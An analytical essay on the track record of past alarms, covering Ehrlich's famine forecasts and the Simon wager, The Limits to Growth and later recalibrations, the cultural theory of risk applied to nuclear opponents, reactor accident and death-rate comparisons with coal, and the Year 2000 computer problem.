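*The Limits to Growth* (1972) was more careful. The Club of Rome, a circle of industrialists, officials and scientists, commissioned it from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included Donella and Dennis Meadows. Their computer model, World3, tracks population, industrial capital, food production, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Equations determine how fast each one rises or falls, given the level of the others. In the "standard run", which leaves the historical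 relationships unchanged, the collapse happens roughly like this:

1. Factories make goods, including the machinery for more factories, so industrial output grows exponentially.
2. Industry uses up the best ores and fuels first, and a rising share of capital has to go into extracting what remains.
3. Eventually there isn't enough left over to replace machines as they wear out, and industry shrinks.
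4. Farming, which by then depends on industrial fertiliser and machinery, shrinks with it. So does health care.
5. Population goes on growing for a while, because birth rates respond slowly, and then deaths overtake births.

Doubling the resources in the model postpones the collapse, but then pollution causes it. Most of the damage results from delays, because by the time shortages or pollution affect people, industry and population have already grown beyond what the planet can support.

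*The Limits to Growth* (1972) concluded that if nothing changed, growth would hit its limits within a hundred years, and that the most likely result was a sudden, uncontrollable decline. It described its computer model runs as showing general tendencies rather than exact predictions, and it included runs in which deliberate policies kept the world stable.

Critics often say that *The Limits to Growth* predicted the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. Those dates come from a table that illustrates exponential growth. If known reserves would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows by a fraction r each year, they last ln(1 + rs)/r years. For copper, s was 36 and r was 0.046, which gives 21 years. The table also gives lifetimes for five times the known reserves, which the critics leave out. For copper, that is 48 years, compared with 180 if use stayed constant. Known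 reserves understate the total supply because mining companies don't pay to look for ore that they won't need for 50 years, and the fivefold figure was itself a guess.

### The critics' evidence

Supporters as well as opponents could easily compare these warnings to religion. In an admiring introduction, Playboy called Ehrlich a "prophet of environmental apocalypse". It also quoted a San Francisco columnist's insult, "the Cassandra of contraception", though Cassandra's prophecies were true. Ehrlich used some religious language himself. He titled one part of his book "Proselytizing Friends and Associates" and modelled its last argument on Pascal's wager, the case for believing in God to be on the safe side. He also quoted the historian Lynn White's view that the remedy for the ecological crisis "must also be essentially religious".

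John Maddox, the editor of the journal *Nature*, opened *The Doomsday Syndrome* (1972) in the same vein. Men with sandwich boards used to announce the end of the world in the street, he wrote, and now sober scientists and politicians had taken over from them. The economist Julian Simon complained of "doomsayers". But if we delete the sandwich boards and the doomsayers, nearly all of their case is still there:

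- **Yields.** Maddox argued that food production was growing faster than population, and that countries with recent famines might soon have to worry about surpluses.
- **Prices.** Simon held that a shortage raises a material's price, which pays people to find more of it, use less or invent something better. Resilience's *Lucky economists, unlucky scientists?* quotes his conclusion that prices eventually end up lower than before the shortage.
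- **Substitution.** Researchers at the University of Sussex reran World3 in 1973 with steady yearly improvements in resource discovery, recycling and pollution control. Quite small rates of improvement postponed the collapse indefinitely.
- **Fertility.** Birth rates had fallen as countries grew richer, and critics such as the biologist Barry Commoner expected poor countries to follow. Ehrlich knew about this pattern but thought it "foolish in the extreme" to count on it in the rest of Asia, Africa or Latin America.

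The Sussex result is probably the most useful of these because it shows where the two sides disagreed. In World3, technology improved in steps, at a cost and after delays, while resource use grew exponentially. The critics assumed that technology would grow exponentially too. Neither assumption followed from the data available in 1972, though the record of the previous century better supported the critics' assumption.

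Simon's own long-range forecasts were sometimes absurd. In 1995 he wrote that humanity already had the technology to supply an ever-growing population for the next 7 billion years. At 1 per cent growth a year, people would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe within about 17,000 years. Ehrlich's arithmetic about the crowded planet fully refutes Simon's claim.

### What happened

| | Late 1960s | 1990 |
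| --- | --- | --- |
| World population | 3.5 billion | 5.3 billion |
| Growth per year | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Births per woman | about 5 | 3.3 |
| Deaths per thousand people per year | about 13 | about 9 |
| Food supply per person per day | about 2,300 kcal | about 2,600 kcal |

These are rounded United Nations estimates. Population grew about as fast as Ehrlich feared, but the death rate fell and people had more to eat.

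Estimates of famine deaths vary a lot. A few million people died in the famines of the 1970s, mainly in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, and between one and two million in those of the 1980s, mostly in Ethiopia and its neighbours. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 alone had killed at least 15 million. Ehrlich's forecast for the 1970s was therefore too high by a factor of at least fifty, and famine deaths fell rather than rose.

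The warnings were often wrong about the causes of famine as well. The economist Amartya Sen found in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bangladesh had more food per head in 1974, the year of its famine, than in the years just before and after. Labourers couldn't buy it because floods had put them out of work and prices had soared. Governments and wars caused many of the famine deaths in Cambodia and Ethiopia.

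India's grain harvest passed the top of Bean's range within two years. It was about 99 million tonnes in 1969–70 and 108 million the year after. The country added roughly 180 million people by 1980, close to the 200 million that Ehrlich's sources expected, and its harvests roughly kept pace. Hundreds of millions of Indians were still badly fed, as in 1968.

### The wager

In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich in the journal *Social Science Quarterly* to a bet that raw materials would not become more expensive. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted and chose five metals: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper they bought $200 worth of each on 29 September 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after allowing for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

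The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade. Knowledge Problem's *Simon V. Ehrlich, Again* notes that all five metals were cheaper in 1990. The bundle had lost more than half its value, and in October Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon had taken the riskier side. *Better lucky than good*, which analyzes the wager as a financial trade, treats Simon as having sold Ehrlich's metals short. A short seller can gain at most the original price if prices fall, but can lose an unlimited amount if they rise. Ehrlich could have lost at most $1,000.

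Simon was also lucky in the timing of the bet. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski 2010) tracks the price of the same bundle from 1900 to 2008 and finds that Ehrlich would have won most of the possible bets. An earlier version of the paper adds that he would have done so "by a wide margin". Knowledge Problem reports a calculation in which Simon wins nearly every ten-year bet that begins between 1980 and 1993, and Ehrlich wins the later ones, largely because commodity prices surged after 2004. Simon benefited from high prices in 1980, after a decade of oil shocks, and from the collapse in 1985 of a cartel that had propped up the price of tin, neither of which had much to do with human ingenuity.

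Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, argues that the bet couldn't have settled whether resources were becoming scarcer. Prices show how scarce one resource is compared with others, so if all of them became scarcer together, their relative prices might not change. Lawn seems right about what prices measure. But Ehrlich's side picked the metals and agreed to the test, and it would have claimed a win if prices had risen.

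The wager shows less than Simon's admirers think, because it covered only five metals over one decade and did not involve food, the subject of Ehrlich's worst mistakes. It does show that the population can grow by 800 million in ten years without making metals more expensive, which Ehrlich had more or less denied.

Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon another bet. Bet On It's *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch* lists the terms, including a warmer climate and more carbon dioxide by 2004, both of which Ehrlich and Schneider would have won. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Econlib (2008) points out that once money was involved, Ehrlich stopped predicting mass starvation and settled for predictions like rising inequality, which is a good argument for making forecasters bet, regardless of who wins.

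### How Ehrlich explained the missing famine

Ehrlich never really conceded that he had been wrong. Later editions of *The Population Bomb* put the famines in "the 1970s and 1980s". Reason quotes him as saying in 2015 that his timetables had no significance, and New Security Beat reports him saying that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today". He also said he had been trying to get people to do something. That may be true, but a reader in 1968 deciding whether India was worth helping needed an accurate timetable.

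Ehrlich's most substantial defence, which he gave to Climate One, was that between 200 and 500 million people had starved or died of nutrition-related illness since the book came out. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't vindicate his forecast. In 1968 he put deaths from starvation at 3.5 million a year at the very least, and called this "a mere handful" compared with what was coming within a decade or so. At that rate, 175 million people would have died over fifty years, so the lower end of his later estimate is about what we would expect if the rate had hardly changed. The estimate also covers half a century, much longer than the period of the forecast.

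This is a clear epistemic failure. He moved the date, then said that dates were unimportant, and changed what he was counting from a surge of famine deaths to the continuing toll of malnutrition. A critic could show all of this from his published words without calling him a prophet.

One possible defence of the famine warnings is that they worked, because people responded by growing more food. The Green Revolution was the spread of new crop varieties through Asia and Latin America. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, had bred wheat with short, stiff stems. Traditional wheat grows tall and falls over when heavily fertilised, but the short plants stay upright and put more of their growth into grain. Breeders in the Philippines did much the same for rice. With irrigation and fertiliser, India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s.

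The dates don't support the defence that Ehrlich's warning averted famine by prompting people to act. Borlaug had been at work since 1944, India imported 18,000 tonnes of his seed in 1966, and Indian farmers were bringing in a record wheat harvest when Ehrlich's book went on sale in the spring of 1968. Ehrlich also wrote that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", which rules out this defence. Earlier warnings have a better claim to have helped prevent famine. Ehrlich mentions that the Indian government predicted in 1959 that food would fall seriously short of needs by 1965–66, and fears of that kind helped to bring money and political support to the breeders. Borlaug warned of a shortage that better farming could prevent, and he helped to prevent it, though he shared Ehrlich's worry about population and said in 1970 that the new crops had only bought time.

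### Coercion in a good cause

In his last chapter, Ehrlich argues that acting on his advice would be safe even if he was wrong, since "people will still be better fed, better housed, and happier". The advice makes this hard to accept. He wanted population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". He endorsed a form of triage in which rich countries would stop sending food to nations judged beyond hope, probably including India, which had received a quarter of the American wheat crop in 1966. When an Indian official proposed sterilising every man with three or more children, Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and supplied helicopters and surgical instruments. He granted that this might be coercion, but called it "coercion in a good cause".

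India ran a mass sterilisation campaign in the mid-1970s, while Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was ruling under emergency powers. Surgeons sterilised more than eight million people in a single year, and teachers could expel pupils whose parents had not had the operation, according to an article that PJ Media (2018) quotes at length. An official inquiry later counted 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. China introduced its one-child policy in 1980, and in 1983 alone its doctors carried out about 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them under duress.

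It is hard to say how much of this the warnings caused. India had run a birth control programme since 1951, and Indians had proposed compulsory sterilisation before Ehrlich's book appeared. The phrase "population bomb" came from a 1954 pamphlet. Ehrlich was the best-known voice of a movement that already included foundations, aid agencies and governments. But that movement made coercion respectable. Robert McNamara, the head of the World Bank, welcomed the Indian campaign, saying the country was at last "moving to effectively address its population problem".

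The link to China's one-child policy is more direct. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced part of the case for the policy to Song Jian, a missile scientist. In 1978 Song met a Dutch mathematician whose work on controlling populations drew on *The Limits to Growth*, and he then produced alarming projections for China's leaders. Some demographers think those leaders had already made up their minds. Either way, forcing women to have abortions did not follow from the equations.

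The coercion also seems to have been largely unnecessary. Births per woman in Brazil fell from about six to fewer than three between 1960 and 1990 without a national programme to limit them. In China, most of the fall came before the one-child policy, although the campaign of the 1970s also used heavy pressure. In 1968 Ehrlich wrote that family planning "doesn't work". The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reports that forty years later he credited the worldwide decline to women's education and jobs, contraception and the cost of large families.

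Ehrlich died in March 2026. A tribute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* called him a visionary. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that the tribute left out his support for forced sterilisation. Demsas's title goes too far, but the objection is fair, because the false alarm did harm mainly through such policies.

### World3 against fifty years of data

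*The Limits to Growth* is harder to judge because the declines in its standard run begin about now. According to Resilience, industrial output in that run falls from the mid-2020s and population from the mid-2030s. In the 2010s the Australian researcher Graham Turner found that the standard run matched the data well.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared newer data with four of the model's scenarios and found that the standard run was no longer among the two closest. One of the two closest scenarios assumes larger resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumes rapid technological progress, and output declines without a collapse. In both, growth stops within about a decade. The data had therefore moved towards the scenarios with more resources and better technology, which Maddox, Simon and the Sussex group had pointed to.

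Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model's inputs until its output fitted the historical record as closely as possible. Much like the standard run, their version overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, but most of the peaks are higher and arrive a few years later. The Seneca Effect's *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* questions their economic data, which may reflect the slump during the COVID-19 pandemic.

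A good fit up to now is weak evidence for the collapse. Until the turning point the model mostly produces rising curves, and simply extending the trends of 1970 would have produced them too. Runs that end in collapse also look much like runs that avoid it until then. Unlike Ehrlich, Nebel and colleagues explained why their dates moved, but if researchers refit the model every ten or fifteen years, the predicted collapse could stay just ahead of the present indefinitely. World industrial output was still growing in 2025. If it is still growing in the late 2030s, with no sign of the predicted fall in food production, the recalibrated run will have failed as well.

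## Opponents of nuclear power described as a sect

Ehrlich's critics used religious words as insults but argued mainly from harvests and prices. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further and offered a theory of why some kinds of organisation expect catastrophe. American opponents of nuclear power were among their main examples. In 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had melted, and by 1982 American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors.

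### How a group chooses its dangers

Nobody can worry about everything, so every society has to choose. The Lele of Zaire lived with fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but the dangers they singled out were barrenness, bronchitis and lightning. Douglas and Wildavsky thought Americans were just as selective. The philosopher Ian Hacking reviewed their book in The New York Review of Books, and the argument he describes goes roughly like this:

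1. The dangers that a community takes seriously tend to protect its way of life. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believed that anyone who ate vegetables and then drank milk would harm the cows. This kept them apart from the farmers living among them.
2. Companies and government departments, at the "center" of society, can hold people with pay, rank or law. A voluntary group on the "border" has none of these. If it also insists that all members are equal, its leaders can't even give orders.
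3. Such a group, which Douglas and Wildavsky call a sect, stays together by contrasting its good members with a corrupt world outside.
4. The outside world has to threaten something vast and irreversible, because a shared fear of that size gives members a reason to stay.

The theory applies whether or not the members believe in God. Douglas and Wildavsky wrote that "either God will punish or nature will punish," and that the sins are the same in both cases.

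Douglas and Wildavsky illustrated their argument with two Anabaptist communities. The Amish treat members as equals, choose leaders by lot and refuse modern tools, and they split angrily when land ran short. The Hutterites give everyone a rank, buy the best machinery and calmly divide a colony when it reaches 150 people. Douglas and Wildavsky grouped Friends of the Earth with the Amish, along with the Clamshell Alliance, which was trying to stop a nuclear plant at Seabrook in New Hampshire. If they were right, these groups' fears came from how the groups were organised and not from measurements of risk.

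The Clamshell Alliance fits Douglas and Wildavsky's theory quite well. It made decisions by consensus, and within about three years it had split over whether cutting through the Seabrook fence counted as violence. The Sierra Club fits less well. Douglas and Wildavsky classed it as a hierarchy, mainly concerned with preserving itself and the wilderness, yet its board came out against new reactors in 1974.

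### Nuclear power as a symbol

Wildavsky (1982) made the theory more political in *Pollution as Moral Coercion*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute's journal. He classified cultures by how sharply a group separates itself from outsiders and how many rules its members must follow. Weak boundaries and few rules produce the competitive individualism of the market, while strong boundaries and many rules produce a hierarchy. A sect has strong boundaries and few rules. It objects to markets because they reward people unequally, and to hierarchies because they rank people.

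Wildavsky argued that sects can't govern for long because they can't accept authority, but that they can threaten the establishment with doom. People can repair a broken machine or replace a defective technology, but if technology threatens life itself, only radical change will do. He called the result an "Armageddon complex" and thought activists had picked nuclear power because it made a good symbol. The plants are massive, big corporations own them, and critics can describe the dangers as hidden and irreversible. He wrote that pollution had become a political weapon and that "there is more to it than that, but not much more."

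This argument contains one good reason that doesn't depend on sects or Armageddon. Wildavsky said that the evidence showed nuclear power to be less dangerous than other sources of energy, and cited a paper by the physicist Bernard Cohen. He was right about coal, at least.

The rest of the article is in tension with itself. Wildavsky argued that nobody can know more than a fraction of the dangers around them, and mentioned that asbestos had once seemed certainly safe. Somebody who believes this shouldn't be confident that a widespread alarm about technology has no physical cause. He also mocked a "litany" of alarms, including one that the earth was exceeding its carbon budget.

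### Hacking's and Shrader-Frechette's replies

Hacking thought Douglas and Wildavsky had asked a good question. London had its last great smog in 1962, before the environmental movement took off, so dirtier air can't fully explain the movement. But he called their theory "scanty and ill-tested" and objected that they kept forgetting that "some pollution is real". Vegetables in a herder's stomach don't make the cows sick, but most of the pollutants that worry Americans do cause discomfort or disease.

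Hacking also complained that the theory neglects changes in the dangers themselves. Douglas had taught for years near an island in the Thames where a plant processed liquefied gas. A 1978 government report estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident there killing more than 1,500 people. Hacking asked whether anyone needs sociology to explain fear of that. The same point applies to reactors, since the number operating in the United States rose from about 20 in 1970 to about 70 in 1979. The movement against nuclear power grew over the same decade, and may simply have been responding to the new reactors.

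Douglas and Wildavsky ended by recommending strong, adaptable central institutions, and admitted a bias towards the center. Hacking replied that this recommendation didn't follow from their analysis. If new technologies keep producing unforeseen dangers, one could equally conclude that society needs a steady supply of border sects to notice them. This seems right, because a group that tends to expect the worst may be the first to notice a real danger, even though it will also raise many false alarms.

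In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette was much more hostile, accusing Douglas, Wildavsky and several defenders of industry of dismissing the public's fears without evidence. The US Department of Energy had gone further and paid a psychiatrist $85,000 to study "irrational fear" of nuclear power. Shrader-Frechette accused Douglas and Wildavsky of the genetic fallacy and argued that their theory was unfalsifiable, because its supporters could always say that people had chosen their fears "indirectly".

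Some of her objections fail. She noted that environmentalists tend to be white, middle-class professionals, and so hardly outsiders. But the theory is about how groups organise themselves, and prosperous people can join a sect. According to Kirkus Reviews, Douglas and Wildavsky themselves listed the rising number of affluent graduates among the reasons the movement grew. She also appealed to Hume to argue that it is "virtually impossible" to establish a cause of any kind, but that argument would rule out most of science, including research on radiation and cancer.

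Shrader-Frechette made a stronger argument when she cited research by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues. They found that scientists and laypeople had roughly the same opinions about reactor safety but disagreed sharply about whether the benefits were worth the risk. If so, opponents could reject the technology without overestimating its danger.

She also reported an argument based on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what reactor operators must pay after an accident. Environmentalists reasoned that operators who needed the limit must expect accidents. This does not follow, because a very unlikely accident could still bankrupt a company. But the law does show that operators were unwilling to risk everything they owned, despite their assurances of safety.

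### Does outlook predict fear?

The test most favourable to the theory was Rothman and Lichter's *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (1987). They compared leaders from several fields and argued that fear of nuclear power was partly a "surrogate" for criticism of American society. Liberalism and alienation together explained more than 40 per cent of the variance in how dangerous these leaders thought nuclear plants were. The political scientist Charles Helm challenged the argument in an exchange titled *Is Opposition to Nuclear Energy an Ideological Critique?* (1988).

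Another survey from the same research project shows why surveys of elites can produce such strong results. For *Nuclear Power* (1983), Cohen and Lichter wrote to 472 people with influence over American nuclear policy in October 1980, and 274 replied. All but 12 of them worked in industry, finance, government, Congress or research. The 12 led activist groups and, unsurprisingly, all wanted to halt nuclear development, because Cohen and Lichter had picked them as opponents. Ten of the 12 called moral considerations very important, compared with a fifth of the industry executives. Cohen and Lichter concluded that empirical findings would not convince the activists, but they had not tested this by showing anyone new findings.

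The survey also recorded forecasts that we can now check. Half of the activists thought American energy needs would not grow by 2000, while majorities in every other group expected growth of 50 to 100 per cent. Energy use rose by about a quarter, so both forecasts were wrong. Five of the 12 activists expected solar heat to make a major contribution by then, but it contributed almost nothing. No activist expected a major contribution from nuclear fission, which supplied a fifth of the country's electricity in 2000.

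Researchers who surveyed ordinary people found much weaker links. Most used questionnaires that Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, devised to measure how egalitarian, individualistic or hierarchical a person's outlook is.

| Survey | People surveyed | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rothman and Lichter, 1987 | American elites | over 40% (nuclear plants) |
| Sjöberg, 1998 | 141 members of a Californian church organisation | 3.4% (average of 51 risks) |
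| Brenot and colleagues, 1998 | 1,022 French adults, a representative sample | 2.8% (nuclear plants) |

A factor that explains 5 per cent of the variance is almost useless for guessing what an individual thinks, because it reduces the typical error by only about 2.5 per cent. Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, concluded that cultural theory "simply is wrong". He suggested that Rothman and Lichter got their high figure partly because they asked about risk in a more political way. Their groups also ranged from military officers to liberal journalists, and choosing people from opposite ends of a scale makes almost any link look stronger.

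In *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France* (1998), Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris more cautiously said they had tested Dake's questionnaire rather than the theory. They found some of the predicted pattern, with egalitarians worrying slightly more about industrial hazards and people who favoured hierarchy worrying more about crime and terrorism. But egalitarian answers correlated with fear of nuclear plants at 0.12, the same as with fear of smoking, and fear of smoking is hard to explain as a protest against big institutions.

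Part of the theory's weakness may come from the questionnaire. Kahan points out in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that someone can score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, in which case the theory makes no clear prediction. He and his collaborators replaced the separate scales with two continuous ones, which measure more consistently. But poor measurement can't explain all of the weakness, because when Sjöberg corrected for it, the variance explained rose only from 5 to 7 per cent. Dake's egalitarian scale also had a flaw that favoured the theory. It included a question about whether technological growth was hindering brotherhood, so people who disliked technology scored as egalitarians by definition.

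Opposition to nuclear power may depend more on trust than on culture. Levi and Holder (1988), in *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy*, questioned 289 students near a nuclear plant and found that opponents knew as many facts about nuclear power as supporters did, but supporters trusted what industry and government told them more. A difference in trust fits the elite surveys as well as the theory of sects does. Whether the supporters' trust was sensible depends on how accurate the official statements were.

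### Core melts since 1975

The most important official statement was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed the ways equipment could fail and multiplied the probabilities along each path to an accident. They estimated that an American reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of melting its core. The study's summary compared the risk of dying in a reactor accident to that of being hit by a meteorite. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary after an outside review found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

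The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so Rasmussen's figure implies about one core melt. Five large power reactors have melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011, which is a rate of 1 in 4,000 reactor-years. But a single tsunami caused the three Fukushima melts, and counting accidents instead of reactors gives about 1 in 7,000. If Rasmussen's rate were right, the chance of three or more accidents would still be about 8 per cent.

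Rasmussen's defenders can fairly say that he studied American plants, and that Chernobyl was a Soviet design with no proper containment building. For American plants alone, his figure implies an expected total of about 0.25 core melts. There has been one, which could easily be bad luck. The defence is weaker for Fukushima, because its reactors were very similar in design to one his team had analysed. The tsunami knocked out backup power for several reactors at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and it invalidates any calculation that treats safety systems as independent.

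Some other assurances proved much less reliable, and opponents who said that officials were too confident were right. In February 1986, two months before the Chernobyl explosion, a Ukrainian minister put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years. *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (1988) describes the accident as the largest release of radioactivity ever recorded in a technological disaster. In 2008 the company that ran Fukushima calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres. The plant's defences were designed for less than 6 metres, and the company had not raised them when a wave of about 15 metres arrived.

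American experts have done better so far. Just after Chernobyl, Lichter and Rothman reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?* that 1,000 leading scientists and engineers had judged American plants safe by about six to one, and no American power reactor has melted down since.

### Deaths compared with coal

Opponents were much less accurate about how many people nuclear power would kill. Three Mile Island released little radiation, and several expert commissions rejected a television documentary's claim that it had caused about 20 cancer deaths. After the Fukushima accident, the United Nations committee on radiation could not attribute any health effects among the public to radiation. The evacuation was far more dangerous. Officials have linked more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the stress and disruption of the disaster, and many of the dead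 were old people who had been moved out of hospitals and nursing homes.

Chernobyl killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months and caused thousands of mostly curable thyroid cancers in people exposed as children. Estimates of its eventual death toll vary enormously. United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would die from the radiation. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) projected deaths across Europe until 2065, and Greenpeace published a higher figure the same year. Alexey Yablokov and two co-authors (2009) produced by far the highest estimate by attributing most of the difference in death rates between contaminated and cleaner regions to radiation, although poverty, alcohol and smoking could explain much of it.

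Dividing each toll by the roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity ever generated gives a death rate that can be compared with coal's. A 2007 study in *The Lancet* estimated that European coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution.

| Estimate of Chernobyl's toll | Deaths | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Nations agencies | 4,000 | 0.04 |
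| Cardis and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.16 |
| Greenpeace | 93,000 | 0.9 |
| Yablokov and co-authors | 985,000 | 10 |

Even by the highest estimate, which few radiation scientists accept, nuclear power's death rate is less than half of coal's. Adding the deaths from the Fukushima evacuation barely changes the figures. Anyone who tried to save lives by opposing a reactor was making a mistake if the alternative was a coal plant.

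Germany made this mistake on a large scale when it closed eight of its 17 reactors after Fukushima and the last three in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data to estimate how other power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. Their 2019 working paper estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. At that rate, the extra deaths would match the United Nations' estimate of deaths from Chernobyl in under four years. The version published in 2022 estimated the total cost to society at 3 to 8 billion euros a year.

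Supporters of the phase-out reply that the calculation leaves out how the phase-out helped build political support for wind and solar power. That may be true, but Germany could have built the wind farms and closed coal plants before nuclear ones.

Opponents also worried about harms that deaths per unit of electricity don't measure. Eleven of the 12 activist leaders in Cohen and Lichter's survey rated the spread of nuclear weapons as a very serious problem. India had made its first bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Ten of the 12 gave the same rating to high-level waste. The United States still has no permanent store for it, though nobody is known to have died from spent fuel stored at its power plants. The death rate also leaves out the hundreds of thousands of people who had to leave their homes after Chernobyl and Fukushima.

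### Low doses and the rules on radiation

Most estimates of Chernobyl's death toll depend on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. At the usual figure of about 5 per cent per sievert, a dose of one millisievert gives each person a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer. If a million people received that dose, about 50 would die, far too few to detect among the roughly 200,000 who would die of cancer anyway. If doses below some threshold are safe, most of the projected deaths will not happen.

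The best recent evidence mostly supports the linear model. David Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed nearly 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. The death rate from solid cancers rose by about 52 per cent per gray (here roughly equal to a sievert), and the effect persisted at low doses. For a worker with a career total of 20 milligrays, that means an increase of about 1 per cent. Effects this small are easy to confuse with those of smoking or other habits, so the study doesn't settle what happens at still lower doses.

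In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider both the model and the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", and to finish revising its regulations by November 2026. In January 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told the Department of Energy to drop the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule.

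The order said the linear model lacks a sound scientific basis, which is a stronger claim than the evidence allows. A better argument for relaxing the rules works even if the model is correct. If an operator spends $10,000 to spare one worker one millisievert, the model implies a cost of $200 million for each death prevented. Spending the same money on closing coal plants would save far more lives.

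## The Year 2000 computer problem

The Year 2000 problem, or "Y2K", should have been far easier to judge than the effects of low doses of radiation, because everyone agreed on the cause and knew the date. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about whether the warnings were mistaken or helped prevent failures.

### A year with two digits

From the 1950s, programmers usually stored a year as its last two digits. Suppose a pension program calculates people's ages by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1965, it correctly gets 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but in 2000 it gets 00 − 65 = −65 instead of 35. Some programs would stop when an age was negative, and others would use the wrong age in the next calculation. A program that ignored the minus sign might start paying a pension to a 35-year-old.

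Programmers began writing years with two digits because punch cards had room for only 80 characters. According to a September 1999 essay in The New York Review of Books, computer memory cost roughly a million times as much in 1960 as in 1999, so leaving out the "19" saved a significant amount of money. Later programmers kept using two digits so that their programs would work with older ones. Peter de Jager, a Canadian, noticed the problem in 1978 while working for IBM. Some forty years later, he told Columbia Engineering that his boss had said to relax because somebody would fix it by 2000.

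Dates were easy to correct but often hard to find. De Jager said a bank might well have more than 50,000 programs, and changing one meant changing every program that exchanged dates with it. Many companies had lost the original code, and some programmers had labelled dates with names that amused them. In *The Night of the Bug*, Knights, Vurdubakis and Willmott repeat a story that many computer functions at Washington State's social services department depended on the word "Bob".

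One short cut, "windowing", kept two-digit years but made the program read 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999. This was quicker, but it only postponed the problem. Also, if two programs used different cut-off years, one could read "40" as 1940 and the other as 2040.

The chips built into equipment, about 50 billion worldwide in everything from factory controls to medical devices, were even harder to check. Owners often didn't know which ones kept a calendar, and the usual fix for a faulty chip was to replace it. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2 to 3 per cent would fail. Testing at the end of 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001 per cent, according to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). For 50 billion chips, this reduced the expected number of failures from at least a billion to about 500,000.

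John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the alarm since 1998, thought the low figure was predictable. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) points out that a device often loses the date when somebody changes its battery, so any device that badly needed the right date would already have failed. This is nearly right, but a device that doesn't need to know the year can still fail. Jeanne Sheldon, who tested software at Microsoft, described an assembly line that measures its speed by dividing output by elapsed time. It would shut down when the elapsed time became negative, though switching it off and on again would fix it.

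### Engineers, forecasters and believers

The people who warned about the fault expected very different things. De Jager mainly wanted organisations to test their systems. In his 1993 article "Doomsday 2000", in the trade magazine Computerworld, he compared the industry to a car accelerating towards a crash. He sometimes exaggerated, and Knights and colleagues quote him as saying that the world economy would stop and that people would have no hot water or power. But he became less worried as the repairs went ahead. By 1999 he was telling reporters it would be safe to fly, and he spent New Year's Eve on a plane from Chicago to London.

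Edward Yardeni, the chief economist of Deutsche Bank, put the chance of a severe worldwide recession at 70 per cent, and later at 60 per cent. He thought failures at some suppliers could disrupt manufacturing around the world because factories had stopped keeping large stocks of parts. Ed Yourdon, a respected writer on software, wrote *Time Bomb 2000* with his daughter Jennifer. Their scenarios ranged from a blip of a couple of days to a ten-year depression, but they favoured the grim ones. Yourdon moved from New York to New Mexico to avoid the chaos he expected, then announced in May 1999 that he would say nothing more on the subject.

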